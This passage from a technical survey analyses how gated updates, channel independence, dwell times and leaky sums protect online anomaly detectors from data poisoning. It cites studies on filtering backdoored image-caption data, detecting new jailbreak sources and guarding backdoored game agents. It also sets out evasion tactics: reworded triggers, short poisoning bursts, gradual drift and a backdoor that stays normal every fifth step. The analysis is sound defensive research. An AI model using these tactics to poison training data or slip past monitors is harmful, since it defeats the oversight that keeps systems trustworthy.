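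A later test in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) checked whether poison designed for one sequence length also worked on another, this time for a difference of 0.4. Poison designed for shorter sequences usually worked on longer ones, but the reverse was rare. For example, poison designed for sequences of 2 also hid the attack from a detector with sequences of 22.

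In that test, all the poison went into the training set at once, with no check on each sample. When both detectors had to accept each sample, the attacker needed 12 samples instead of 5. This suggests that much of the extra protection came from checking each sample on entry, although the two tests are not exactly comparable.

Changing the type of network made a bigger difference. Kravchik and colleagues used poison designed for the autoencoder against a convolutional network, which processes readings with small sliding filters. The poison failed in all 70 configurations they tried, even though it reduced the convolutional network's error by a similar amount. Two different kinds of network might therefore make a stronger pair than two autoencoders. But this attacker hadn't considered the convolutional network when designing the poison, whereas the attacker in the paired test knew about both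 autoencoders. An attacker who knew about both kinds of network might do better.

Kravchik and colleagues argue that duplicate sensors protect against faults but not against a targeted attack, because they usually share a location, physical protection and a supplier, so an attacker who reaches one can reach the others. Signals that depend on one another physically are harder to falsify together.

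The 2022 study illustrates this with a simulated chemical plant. When the attacker changed one sensor's readings, the plant's controllers altered flows and levels elsewhere, and these side effects at first revealed the poisoning. The researchers had to train one model to predict the other signals and another to predict when the plant would shut down.

With that help, all four planned attacks succeeded, using 4 to 11 poisoned samples each. The detector raised no alert in three of them, and in the fourth it raised one only just before the shutdown. The related signals all fed into one autoencoder, so the detector did not evaluate them separately.

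### Agreement between views of the same data

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used agreement to remove poison from large collections of images with captions or other text. It filters a fixed collection before a model trains on it, so the tests do not cover a live update stream, but they do show how agreement performs against attackers who know the rule.

TraceGuard looks for patterns that many poisoned samples must share in order to influence the model. It uses existing image and text models to calculate six features for each sample. One feature measures whether similar images come with similar text, for example, and another measures how often a phrase recurs in the collection. TraceGuard combines the features into five rankings of suspicion and counts how many of them place the sample in the most suspicious tenth:

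a_i = Σ 1{r_v(i) ≥ 0.9}, summed over the five rankings v,

where r_v(i) is sample i's position in ranking v, from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious), and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

TraceGuard looks for a cutoff that separates samples with high vote counts from the rest, rather than requiring a fixed number of votes for removal. It may then revise the selection by finding phrases that the suspicious samples share or a sharp drop in one of the features.

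If the five rankings were independent, a clean sample would have about a 0.9% chance of reaching the top tenth in at least three of them. The rankings share features, so they are not independent, and Li and colleagues treat the count as a measure of agreement rather than a probability of poisoning.

TraceGuard removes a sample when enough rankings flag it, whereas a k-of-n gate accepts an update when enough signals agree. Requiring more rankings to agree would therefore make TraceGuard remove fewer clean samples but let more poison through. An attacker would only have to fool enough rankings to keep the number of flags below the threshold.

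Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned samples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The next best filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned samples and 23.0% of the clean ones. In 13 of the 19 set-ups, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time against a model trained on the filtered data.

Keeping the rankings separate mattered. When Li and colleagues averaged the six features into one ranking and removed the same number of samples, the success rates of five selected attacks ranged from 24% to 100%, compared with at most 3.2% for the full method. Averaging can hide a sample that looks very suspicious on one feature but ordinary on the others.

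Removing most of the poisoned samples did not always stop an attack. In one case, TraceGuard removed 91% of them, but the attack's success rate was 94%, slightly higher than without the filter.

Li and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of TraceGuard. The attacker could reword the target text to avoid repeating the same phrase, adjust the images to fit in better with their neighbours, or do both. The table compares two backdoor attacks, BadCLIP++ and Text-Guided Backdoor, with and without these changes.

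| Attack | Poison removed | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++, original | 100% | 87.4% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++, four wordings | 100% | 87.3% | 9.0% |
| BadCLIP++, four wordings and altered images | 1% | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, original | 100% | 26.5% | 1.6% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, two wordings | 12.7% | 33.9% | 16.5% |

For BadCLIP++, new wordings alone did not help the attacker. Altering the images as well got almost all the poison past the filter but ruined the attack, which supports Li and colleagues' idea that poison must leave some shared pattern to work. Text-Guided Backdoor is a counterexample, because two alternative wordings hid most of its poison from the filter without weakening the attack. The attack's success rate varied widely between training runs, so its exact figures are uncertain.

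TraceGuard also removed clean data when there was no attack. It discarded 5% to 10% of the samples in clean collections from a single source and 20% of those in a clean collection that combined four sources equally. In the mixed collection, it removed 6% of one source's samples and 41% of another's. A detector with a similar filter could lose much of the data from a legitimate new source and so adapt too slowly to a real change.

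TraceGuard would need changes before it could protect a live stream, because it ranks each sample against the whole collection. For collections of about 100,000 samples, the calculations took roughly half an hour to an hour. An attacker who poisons a stream gradually may also put only a few poisoned samples in each batch, and TraceGuard sometimes fails when poison is scarce. At all four BadCLIP++ poisoning rates below 5% that Li and colleagues tested, TraceGuard discarded a tenth of the data but missed every poisoned sample.

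## When the signals are not independent

The probabilities for the two-of-three and three-of-three rules assumed that an attacker has to fool each channel separately. For a gate on updates, channels are independent if controlling one doesn't help an attacker fool the others. Channels that come from different suppliers and run different software can still be dependent if they rely on the same data.

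For channels to be independent, their errors should not coincide even when someone is trying to cause them. Tests with random faults do not measure this. The channels' readings can still be correlated. Readings from two level sensors in one tank should rise and fall together, or neither sensor could check the other.

In *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that checks 17 sensor channels on a hydraulic rig against one another. The detector flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel. They then let an attacker who controlled one to four channels try to mislead a model that predicts the condition of the rig's parts. For 64.7% of the combinations of channels and predictions, the attacker could shift the prediction without changing the detector's output, to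 a first approximation.

That detector measured mismatch between the channels in eight ways. The blind share rose to at least 98.9% with four or fewer measures and fell to zero with all 85. But a blind spot does not guarantee a working attack. Chebolu and colleagues searched 680 cases for one and found 94 in which the attacker could make a faulty part look healthier without raising an alarm. They tested only an alarm rule, so no detector learned from the false readings.

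### How channels come to fail together

Engineers call it a common cause failure when several parts of a redundant system fail for the same reason. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can undo the benefit of redundancy. The channels that guard a detector's updates can share a cause of failure in several ways.

**Shared data.** When three models read the same log file, their votes all rest on the same evidence. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) simulated reviewers voting on changes to computer systems, such as deleting a database. A change needed two of three votes to pass. Three copies of one model with the same faulty evidence approved 97.3% of unsafe changes, and three different models with that evidence approved 96.8%. Three copies of one model with separate evidence approved 6.7%. He and Yu chose the failure probabilities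 and ran no real models, so the figures illustrate the logic but don't measure how real reviewers behave.

They also propose counting the minimum number of underlying faults needed to affect enough voters to pass a change. If one corrupted database feeds two voters under a two-of-three rule, a single fault is enough. Adding voters while still requiring two yes votes never raises this number, because those two voters can still pass the change.

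A defender can instead separate the data on purpose. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a fixed rule to split a training set into non-overlapping parts, trains one model on each part and takes the most common answer. A poisoned sample enters only one part, so it changes at most one vote. If 60 of 100 models answer "attack" and 40 answer "normal", nine added samples cannot change the result.

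In tests, this method guaranteed the answers for at least half of a set of handwritten digits against more than 500 inserted samples. On a harder set of images, the guarantee held against only nine inserted samples. Both training sets were fixed, but in a live update stream, an attacker who supplies a steady share of the samples would eventually reach every part of the data.

Models trained for the same task can have the same weaknesses. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, designed malicious traffic to evade one neural network and tested it on other network intrusion detectors. Training an ensemble of models on such traffic cut the attacks' average success rate from 41% to 3%, but Alatawi cautions that an ensemble alone does not guarantee robustness. These attacks disguised traffic rather than poisoning training data.

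Systems developed separately can still fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models' errors coincide more when the models share a developer or base architecture, and also when the models are more accurate.

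Signals are not independent if they share infrastructure. Kravchik and colleagues raised this objection to duplicate sensors. Channels that otherwise look separate can also share a network link or a database.

Channels may also have unequal influence when a system blends their data. Shen (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, found that an attacker who falsified only the GPS signal could take over a self-driving car's position estimate, even though it combined several sensors. On six recorded drives, the attack pushed the car off the road at least 97% of the time. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five designs and found them much more vulnerable to attacks on the camera than on the radar, because they relied mainly on the camera.

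A single object or event can mislead different kinds of sensor. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao and colleagues (2021) designed a 3D-printed object that cars failed to detect with either a camera or LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

An attacker can also coordinate two devices. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted matching camera and LiDAR data for a non-existent car or pedestrian into 400 recorded street scenes, and the detection model reported the false object in 85.5% of them. They simulated the sensor data and did not build the equipment, which would have to keep both signals aligned in space and time.

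Channels that start out independent can lose their independence during training if they learn from each other. According to *Endo-SemiS* (2025), a study of medical video, a network that is consistently wrong can bias another network that learns alongside it. In *Collaborative Learning for Semi-Supervised LiDAR Semantic Segmentation* (2026), performance collapsed midway through training when models learned from one another in the simplest way. Neither study included an attacker.

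### The three-channel example with a shared cause

Suppose a shared cause fools all three channels with probability 0.05. When it is absent, the attacker fools each channel separately with probability q. To keep each channel's total at 0.1, as before, q must satisfy

0.05 + 0.95q = 0.1, so q = 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.0526.

A false change passes the two-of-three rule if the shared cause occurs, or if it does not occur and the attacker fools at least two channels separately:

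P = 0.05 + 0.95 × [3q²(1 − q) + q³] ≈ 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0080 ≈ 0.058.

For the three-of-three rule, the attacker must fool all three:

P = 0.05 + 0.95 × q³ ≈ 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00015 ≈ 0.050.

| Votes required | A false change passes, independent channels | A false change passes, shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.271 | 0.192 |
| Two of three | 0.028 | 0.058 |
| Three of three | 0.001 | 0.050 |

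Requiring a third vote made a forced update 28 times less likely when the channels were independent, but with the shared cause it lowers the probability by only about an eighth. Under a three-of-five rule, the probability of a forced update is 0.051, compared with 0.009 for independent channels. Adding more channels cannot bring it below 0.05 if the shared cause also causes false votes in them. Requiring the third vote still blocks as many real changes as it did with independent channels, if the channels detect those changes independently.

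The one-of-three figure falls because, when failures coincide, there are more occasions on which no channel fails. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives a similar calculation for two steps in an automated security system. With the measured correlation between their errors included, the probability that at least one step fails falls from 0.0975 to 0.0833, while the probability that both fail rises from 0.0025 to 0.0167.

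A formula that He and Yu use shows where the dependence comes from. Let F₁ and F₂ equal 1 when the attacker fools channels 1 and 2, and let Z equal 1 when the shared cause is present. Then

Cov(F₁, F₂) = E[Cov(F₁, F₂ | Z)] + Cov(E[F₁ | Z], E[F₂ | Z]).

The first term measures the dependence that remains once Z is known, and is zero here. The second term comes from the shared cause and equals 0.05 × 0.95 × (1 − q)² ≈ 0.043, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 between the two channels' failures. A defender who tests the channels only while the shared cause is absent would therefore find them independent.

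The 5% figure also holds only if the shared cause occurs by chance. If an attacker can trigger it at will, for example through write access to a common database, even the three-of-three rule offers no protection.

### Radio receivers that share what they learn

In *When Does Spatial Cooperation Help?*, Ardic and Koyuncu (2026) simulated a network of radio receivers that learn the normal background power and raise an alarm when an unauthorised transmitter appears. If the transmitter stays on, the receivers may learn its signal as part of the background. Unlike most of the studies above, this one tests rules for what a detector may learn.

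Receiver i stores a background level θᵢ in decibels (dB). Its reading xᵢ is the true background plus random noise, plus the transmitter's signal whenever that reaches the receiver. After each reading, the receiver updates its level:

θᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ θⱼ(t) + η qᵢ(t)[xᵢ(t) − θᵢ(t)].

The sum averages the receiver's own level and its neighbours' levels, with weights Wᵢⱼ. The other term moves the level a little towards the latest reading, as in the simple moving baseline, with a learning rate η of 0.015. The gate qᵢ is 1 if the receiver may learn from the reading and 0 otherwise.

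To set the gate, each receiver keeps a running average ζᵢ of how far its readings have strayed from its learned level, measured in units of the noise. The average covers roughly the last ten readings. Ardic and Koyuncu compare two gates:

- The local gate lets the receiver learn if |ζᵢ| is at most a threshold τ, which they set to 1.
- The spatial gate adds up the ζ values of the receiver and its neighbours and divides by the square root of their number. It lets the receiver learn if this combined value is within τ, or if the receiver's own value is within τ/2.

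The τ/2 condition prevents the neighbours' evidence from stopping a receiver whose own readings look clean. The full cooperative learner uses the spatial gate and also stops averaging with any neighbour that reports an anomaly or whose level poorly fits the receiver's own readings.

### How poison reaches a receiver the transmitter never hits

Without gates or exclusions, the receivers' expected levels depend on how often the transmitter hits each receiver, and it makes no difference whether it hits them together. The proof relies on the update being linear. Ardic and Koyuncu write all the levels as one vector θ and all the readings as another vector x, so that

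θ(t+1) = Mθ(t) + ηx(t),

where the fixed matrix M combines the averaging with the pull of the old levels. Applying this repeatedly gives

θ(t) = Mᵗθ(0) + η Σ Mᵗ⁻¹⁻ˢ x(s), summed over s from 0 to t − 1.

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms are correlated. The expected reading at each receiver is the background plus the probability of a hit times the transmitter's power at that receiver. This does not depend on the probability that two hits coincide. Correlation can still affect how widely the levels vary around their expected values.

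The expected error at a clean receiver therefore grows linearly with p, the share of the time the transmitter hits each receiver within its reach. The simulations used a chain of four receivers, where the transmitter added 1.8, 1.8, 0.8 and 0 dB and the noise had a standard deviation of 1 dB. The fourth receiver never picked up the signal, but its learned level still shifted by about 0.451p − 0.055 dB. The −0.055 dB arises because the receiver lags behind a drifting background, and a run without the transmitter gave almost the same value.

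At p = 0.5 the shift is about 0.17 dB, which is small compared with the noise. But each receiver has its own antenna and the attacker has no access to the fourth one, so sharing models is enough to make the receivers dependent.

### When combining receivers helps detection

Ardic and Koyuncu also tested mean fusion, an alarm rule that adds the deviations of all N receivers and divides the sum by √N. If the transmitter affects only one of four receivers, including the clean readings halves its signal. If it affects all four equally, fusion doubles the signal.

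The table shows how much higher the detection rate was with mean fusion than with the best single receiver, in percentage points, when p = 0.5. Within each row, all the rules had the same false-alarm rate.

| Setting | Uncorrelated hits | Correlation of 0.5 | All hits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false alarms | +0.1 | +3.8 | +7.5 |
| 20% false alarms | +6.9 | +5.5 | +4.1 |
| 1% false alarms, signal tripled | +16.0 | +8.0 | +0.1 |
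| 1% false alarms, signal quadrupled | +25.0 | +12.5 | 0.0 |

Correlation helps fusion detect weak signals, which may be noticeable only when they reach several receivers at once. Ardic and Koyuncu prove that correlation never hurts if the combined signal stays at or below the alarm threshold even when every receiver within reach is hit. The first row meets this condition, with a largest combined signal of 2.20 and a threshold of 2.33. A strong signal, however, can trigger the alarm through one receiver, so fusion has more chances to catch it when hits are scattered. Simultaneous hits add little to what the best receiver already detects.

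Fusion can also make detection worse. It detected less than the best single receiver at p = 0.2 and correlations up to about 0.4, and it lost 3.6 points in a grid of nine receivers with p = 0.5 and uncorrelated hits. Raising an alarm when any receiver exceeds its threshold gained at most 1.2 points in the four-receiver chain, because the thresholds had to be higher to keep the false alarm rate the same.

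### How much contamination the gates admit

For the update gates, Ardic and Koyuncu measured the share of contaminated samples that the receivers learned from. The local gate admitted between 37% and 44% of these at every level of correlation. With uncorrelated hits and p = 0.2, the cooperative learner admitted 65%, compared with 44% for the local gate. At p = 0.5 the gap was smaller, 50% against 42%.

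The ranking reversed as the correlation grew. When the transmitter hit all the receivers in range together half the time, the cooperative learner admitted 12%, less than a third of what the local gate admitted.

The poor results with uncorrelated hits came mainly from excluding neighbours. At p = 0.5, the spatial gate admitted 41.4% when receivers kept averaging with all their neighbours, about the same as the local gate. Excluding neighbours added 8.6 percentage points. A receiver that stops averaging with clean neighbours loses their steadying effect on its level, so it absorbs more of the transmitter's signal. Later contaminated readings then look normal, and the gate reopens sooner.

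The share of contaminated samples that the cooperative learner admits depends on more than the probability of simultaneous hits. In two settings, the transmitter hit all three receivers within reach at once about 20% and 22% of the time, but the learner admitted 15.9% of contaminated samples in the first and 42.9% in the second. In the first setting every hit reached all three receivers, while in the second many hits reached only some of them.

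On the nine-receiver grid, the local gate admitted 80% to 81% of contaminated samples. The cooperative learner admitted 83.4% when hits were uncorrelated and 52.8% when they were fully correlated, so even in its best case it learned from more than half of them.

### Correlated evidence and correlated compromise

Correlation helped the defender in these gating simulations but helped the attacker in the three-channel calculation. Ardic and Koyuncu assume that the transmitter can change what the receivers measure but cannot alter their reports or models, so when it affects several receivers together, the defender gets more accurate evidence of the intrusion. In the three-channel calculation, the shared cause misleads the defender by making several channels support a false change.

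The spatial gate tends to close when several receivers deviate from their learned levels, whereas a k-of-n gate opens when enough channels support a change. A strong transmitter heard by every receiver could therefore keep the spatial gate closed, but it could open a k-of-n gate by itself if each receiver counts as a channel. To distinguish such a transmitter from a real change in the background, a k-of-n gate needs evidence that the transmitter cannot affect, such as a register of licensed transmitters, and must not let the receivers outvote that evidence.

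*Collaborative spectrum sensing in the presence of byzantine attacks* (Anand, Rawat and colleagues, 2010) shows that when the share of receivers sending false reports exceeds a threshold, combining reports becomes useless, and weighting receivers by reputation does not help. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) puts this threshold at 50%, at least for large networks. If all receivers are equally accurate and half of them report the opposite of what they detect, then on average half of the reports will be "occupied" whether or not anyone is transmitting.

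These results concern a fixed detection task, in which the receivers do not learn. A dishonest receiver in Ardic and Koyuncu's network could send its neighbours a false background level as well as a false report. Their simulations do not show how well the cooperative learner would perform if that happened.

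## Requiring a change to persist before learning from it

An attacker who controls a cause shared by several channels can make those channels agree on a false change immediately. A dwell time, the period a change must last before the detector learns from it, forces the attacker to sustain the false change while the defender can notice it. The detector must also wait that long before learning from real changes, so a dwell time always delays its adaptation.

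### Three forms of the rule

The simplest form counts consecutive windows. The detector computes a statistic C_t for each window of data, such as the average distance from normal, and may learn from the change only if the last L values all reach a threshold τ:

C_t ≥ τ, C_{t−1} ≥ τ, …, C_{t−L+1} ≥ τ.

A single window below the threshold restarts the count.

A leaky sum adds each new piece of evidence, s_t, to a total that shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step:

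u_t = λu_{t−1} + s_t, with λ between 0 and 1.

The detector may update when u_t reaches a threshold. A quiet window lowers the total but does not erase it.

With a holding period of length H, the detector stores new data and, at time t, trains only on samples that arrived by time t − H. The delay gives late labels, other checks and human reviewers more time to find something wrong with the data, but it does not test whether a change has lasted.

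### How often chance passes three windows

Suppose clean data push a window over the threshold 5% of the time. If the windows are independent, three in a row all exceed it with probability 0.05³, or one in 8,000. A detector that checked hourly and acted on single windows would respond to a false trigger about once a day. If it required three in a row, it would respond to one about once a year.

Clean data are rarely independent from one window to the next. A hot afternoon or a large file transfer can affect several windows in a row. Suppose the window after a false trigger also triggers falsely with probability r, whatever happened earlier. Three given consecutive windows then all trigger with probability 0.05r², and runs of at least three begin at a rate of 0.05(1 − r)r² per window.

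| Chance that one false trigger follows another | Chance that three given windows all trigger | Average gap between such runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.0125% | 8,421 windows |
| 20% | 0.2% | 625 windows |
| 50% | 1.25% | 160 windows |
| 80% | 3.2% | 156 windows |

At 50%, the hourly detector would act on a false run about once a week instead of once a year. At 80%, it would do so hardly any more often, because the triggers form fewer but longer runs. A defender should therefore count runs in clean recordings instead of multiplying the rate for single windows.

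Overlapping windows are dependent even when the readings are independent. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calculates this effect for Persist-3, a detector that requires three consecutive windows of ten prompts each. Each window starts one prompt after the last, so neighbouring windows share nine prompts. Together the three windows cover only W + L − 1 = 12 prompts, where W is the window length and L is the number of windows.

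Their bound on the false-alarm rate depends on an effective number of observations,

(LW)² / Σ a_h²,

where a_h is the number of windows that contain prompt h. Eight of the twelve prompts appear in all three windows, two appear in two and two appear in one. The sum of squares is therefore 8 × 9 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 82, and the effective number is 900/82 ≈ 11. Three separate windows would contain 30 observations and a single window contains 10, so the second and third windows add the equivalent of about one observation. For independent, normally distributed readings and a 5% false-trigger rate, three windows that overlap this much all trigger about 2% of the time, not 0.0125%.

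The delay for a real change depends on how clearly each window shows it. If each window independently recognises the change with probability q, the average wait for L in a row is

(1 − q^L) / (q^L(1 − q)) windows.

With q = 0.9, requiring three windows raises the average wait from 1.1 windows to 3.7. With q = 0.5, it rises from 2 to 14, so the rule delays subtle changes far more than obvious ones.

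An attacker can block the update completely by making one window in every three look normal. The M-out-of-N rule from radar detection, which Qian and colleagues cite as a precedent, tolerates such gaps. Accepting any three of five windows makes a real change more likely to pass, as it did with channels. But if the windows are independent, false triggers then pass with probability 0.0012, about nine times as often as with three out of three.

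### Adding up evidence that fades

*Black-Mamba* (Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta, 2026) uses a leaky sum to decide when a forecasting model should update itself. The evidence s_t comes from the model's latest prediction error. After each update, the model resets or reduces the total so that the same evidence does not immediately cause another update.

If the evidence averages μ per step, the total levels off near μ/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.9 and a threshold of 5, constant evidence of 1 per step pushes the total over the threshold on the seventh step and toward a limit of 10. With constant evidence of 0.4, the total levels off at 4 and never crosses the threshold. An attacker must therefore keep the average below 0.5 to avoid an update, or above 0.5 for long enough to force one.

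Random noise builds up more slowly than steady evidence. If the noise in each step has standard deviation σ, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of at most σ/√(1 − λ²), or 2.3σ for λ = 0.9. Steady evidence grows tenfold, so it stands out from the noise about 4.4 times as clearly as in a single step. If no single noise value exceeds b in size, the probability of a false trigger at any given step is at most

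exp(−τ²(1 − λ²) / (2b²)).

With b = 1, this bound is 9.3% for a threshold of 5 and 0.23% for a threshold of 8. At the higher threshold, steady evidence of 1 per step takes 16 steps to cross it instead of 7.

The bound assumes that the noise averages zero at each step, whatever came before, so it does not cover autocorrelated noise. The defender also needs to adjust the evidence so that it averages zero when nothing has changed. Raw prediction errors are never negative, so their sum would grow even without drift. A leaky sum doesn't guarantee a minimum wait, because one piece of evidence of size 5 crosses a threshold of 5 immediately. If the defender caps each piece at 1, crossing the threshold takes at least seven steps.

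Soriano and colleagues tested the leaky sum as an update rule on seven artificial streams with drift. It made 52.19% as many updates as a model that updated at every step, and kept 98.9% of that model's improvement in mean squared error over one that never updated. The hardest fifth of the stream segments received 1.87 times as many updates as the easiest fifth. On real exchange rates, the model updated at only 7.5% to 10.4% of steps.

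None of these tests included an attacker. Since the model updates most when its predictions are worst, someone who can cause prediction errors can influence when it learns. The rule also doesn't check whether the data behind the errors are genuine.

### Learning from a change because it lasts, or refusing it

One persistence rule lets a detector learn from an unusual change once it has lasted long enough, while the opposite rule prevents it from learning from unusual data no matter how long they last.

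The moving baseline from the first section follows the refusal rule, so it never adapts to a jump from 0 to 5. If the defender lets the baseline move after three consecutive windows of alarms, it can follow the jump. However, an attacker can then teach it a false level of 5 by holding that level for three windows.

| What happens in the stream | Learn once the change lasts | Refuse unusual data |
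|---|---|---|
| A brief false change | Keeps it out | Keeps it out |
| A long false change | Learns it | Keeps it out |
| A false change in very small steps | Learns it | Learns it |
| A lasting real change | Learns it after a delay | Becomes stale |

Neither rule is safe against gradual poisoning. A detector that refuses unusual data still learns each small step. A detector that waits for a lasting change may ignore the first steps, but once they add up to a clear difference, that difference persists and the detector learns it.

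Waiting helps only if someone or something uses the extra time to look for an attack. Suppose an operator has a 20% chance of exposing a continuing attack in each window. The attack then goes undetected for three windows with probability 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, and for ten windows with probability 0.11. If nobody investigates, waiting delays a patient attacker but doesn't stop the attack.

### Short bursts against a smoothed gate

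Ardic and Koyuncu tested the refusal rule in their simulated network of radio receivers. The running average behind each receiver's smoothed gate is a rescaled leaky sum, but here a high value blocks the update instead of allowing it:

ζ(t) = (1 − α)ζ(t−1) + αz(t), with α = 0.1,

where z is the latest deviation in units of the noise. This gives the gate a memory of about ten samples, while the learner averages over about 67.

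An attacker can exploit the gate's memory by transmitting in bursts. At the most exposed receivers, the transmitter adds 1.8 units to each reading. Ignoring noise and changes in the learned background, a single contaminated sample raises the average by only 0.18, and n in a row raise it to 1.8(1 − 0.9ⁿ). The gate's threshold is 1, so the gate closes only after eight contaminated samples in a row.

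Ardic and Koyuncu had the transmitter contaminate 100 samples within a window of 400, varying the length of its bursts but not the signal strength. The receivers learned from 8.6% of the contaminated samples when they came in one burst of 100, and from 99.6% when each burst was a single sample. The share of contaminated samples that raised an alarm also fell, from 95.2% to 6.7%.

The damage also increased. With a single long burst, the learned background ended 0.07 dB too low. With single-sample bursts, it ended 0.27 dB too high, within 11% of the error for a receiver with no gate. Most of the change in the gate's performance occurred around a burst length of ten, which matches the length of its memory.

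A second gate, which checks each reading separately, is much less sensitive to timing. It admitted about 62% of contaminated samples for most burst lengths and wrongly rejected 1.7% of clean ones. For bursts of up to 25 samples, the background error stayed near 0.05 dB. The error was small despite the high admission rate, probably because the gate rejected the readings furthest from normal, which would have moved the background most.

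The per-sample gate did worse against one long burst, admitting 71.8% of contaminated samples and allowing an error of 0.14 dB. When both gates had to accept a reading, the fewest contaminated samples got through at every burst length, and the upward error was at most 0.04 dB. In these simulations, checking data over two timescales worked better than checking over either alone, but some contamination still got through.

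### What happens when learning stops

In another experiment, Ardic and Koyuncu kept the transmitter on for 800 samples while the true background drifted. A receiver without a gate learned the signal as background and stopped raising an alarm after about 150 samples. A receiver with a gate kept its alarm on throughout, but its learned background stayed frozen and was 0.79 dB too low near the end of the transmission. After the transmitter stopped, the gated receiver needed 306 samples on average to recover.

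A drift-aware version estimates the background's rate of change as well as its level. When the gate closes, the receiver stops learning from new readings but keeps moving its background estimate at the last known rate. This version's error near the end was 0.36 dB, and it recovered in 50 samples.

The attacker can poison the estimated rate as well as the level. When the transmitter gradually increased its power to 1.8 dB over 1,200 samples, its signal passed every gate in every run. The frozen-gate receiver's background rose by 1.73 dB. The drift-aware receiver's rose by 1.84 dB and then overshot to 2.01 dB, because it kept following the false trend after the power stopped rising.

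The slow increase passed the gate because the learned background stayed close to the signal. The power rose by 1.8/1,200 = 0.0015 dB per sample, and each receiver corrected 1.5% of the remaining difference at every step. The background therefore trailed the signal by about 0.0015/0.015 = 0.1 dB, far below the gate's threshold of 1. The increase would have had to be at least ten times as fast to close the gate. A longer averaging period would not help, because the average deviation itself is too small.

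### Persistence as an alarm rule

Qian and colleagues used their Persist-3 detector to test persistence against an attacker who keeps changing methods. The detector monitors a stream of jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a language model give a harmful response) and raises an alarm when they appear to come from a new attack method. Its parameters stay fixed, so the tests cover a rule for raising alarms, not one for updating the detector.

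For each known method k, Persist-3 calculates a p-value p_k(x) for prompt x. This is roughly the share of stored prompts from that method that look at least as unusual for it as x does. The detector then averages the evidence against each method over the last ten prompts and takes the smallest average:

C_t = min over k of (1/10) Σ −log p_k(x_r), summed over r from t − 9 to t.

A high C_t means even the best-matching known method fits the recent prompts poorly. If C_t reaches the threshold three times in a row, the system escalates all later prompts, for instance to stricter review.

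Qian and colleagues tested how often the detector recognises a new method when the attacker switches after a fixed number of prompts. In one test, every segment of the stream came from new methods, and in the other, new and known methods alternated between segments. The table shows the share of new-method segments with an alarm and the share of streams with at least one alarm on such a segment.

| Prompts before each switch | Only new methods: segments | Only new methods: streams | New and known alternate: segments | New and known alternate: streams |
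|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 75% | 8% | 61% |
| 12 | 55% | 77% | 45% | 68% |
| 24 | 57% | 77% | 46% | 65% |

Alternating with known methods every three prompts hid most of the new segments, because the familiar prompts kept lowering the average. The radio transmitter's short bursts exploited the same weakness. But the attacker had many chances to be caught, and 61% of the streams triggered an alarm at some point. One detection may be enough for an alarm that stays on, but a gate that must keep poison out of every update depends on the detection rate for single segments, which was much lower. The test did not include an attacker who watched the detector and timed each switch to avoid detection.

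Switching between known methods can also cause alarms when no new method is present. Persist-3 raised an alarm in 61% of streams that switched every 5 prompts, compared with 2.7% of streams that switched every 40. A window that mixes two known methods may fit neither. If a defender used these alarms to trigger updates, an attacker could force updates by alternating between known methods.

Requiring more consecutive windows improved detection, from 20.7% of new methods with one window to 46.7% with three and 52.1% with four. Qian and colleagues reset the threshold for each run length to meet the same limits on false alarms in validation. A longer run is harder to achieve, but requiring one removes isolated false triggers, which allows a lower threshold. The average delay before detection rose from 8.62 prompts with two windows to 9.99 with four.

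Using more of the history also improved detection. On streams of 1,000 prompts, a detector that accumulated evidence from the whole history recognised 64.8% of new methods, compared with 45.8% for Persist-3. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known method. Limiting the cumulative detector to the last ten prompts cut its detection rate to 37.7%. Persist-3 has the advantage that old prompts stop affecting its decisions after twelve new ones.

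Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, used consecutive detections to decide when to override a game-playing program that might contain a backdoor. At each step, they compare the program's probability p_k of choosing each action k with the mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k from clean runs:

D_t = ½ Σ ((p_k − μ_k)/σ_k)², summed over the actions k.

A step counts as abnormal if D_t exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs, so about 5% of steps in clean runs are false triggers. After five abnormal steps in a row, the guard has a 50% chance of replacing the program's chosen action with the usual action at that point in a clean run. If the steps were independent, the probability of five false triggers in a row would be about 3 in 10 million. But consecutive steps in a game are closely related, so the true rate is probably much higher.

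In the game Breakout, the program scored an average of 445 without the trigger, 33 with it, and 518 with both the trigger and the guard. In Pong, the corresponding scores were 16.9, 2.1 and 18.2. Yu and colleagues found that the guard worked best when it required an intermediate number of consecutive detections, since it intervened too early with too few and too late with too many.

BehaviorGuard changes the program's actions but not what it learns, so the result supports persistence only as a response rule. Yu and colleagues did not test attackers who try to keep D_t low. An attacker could also evade the formula with a backdoor that behaved normally on every fifth step, since it would never produce five detections in a row.

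### Holding data back

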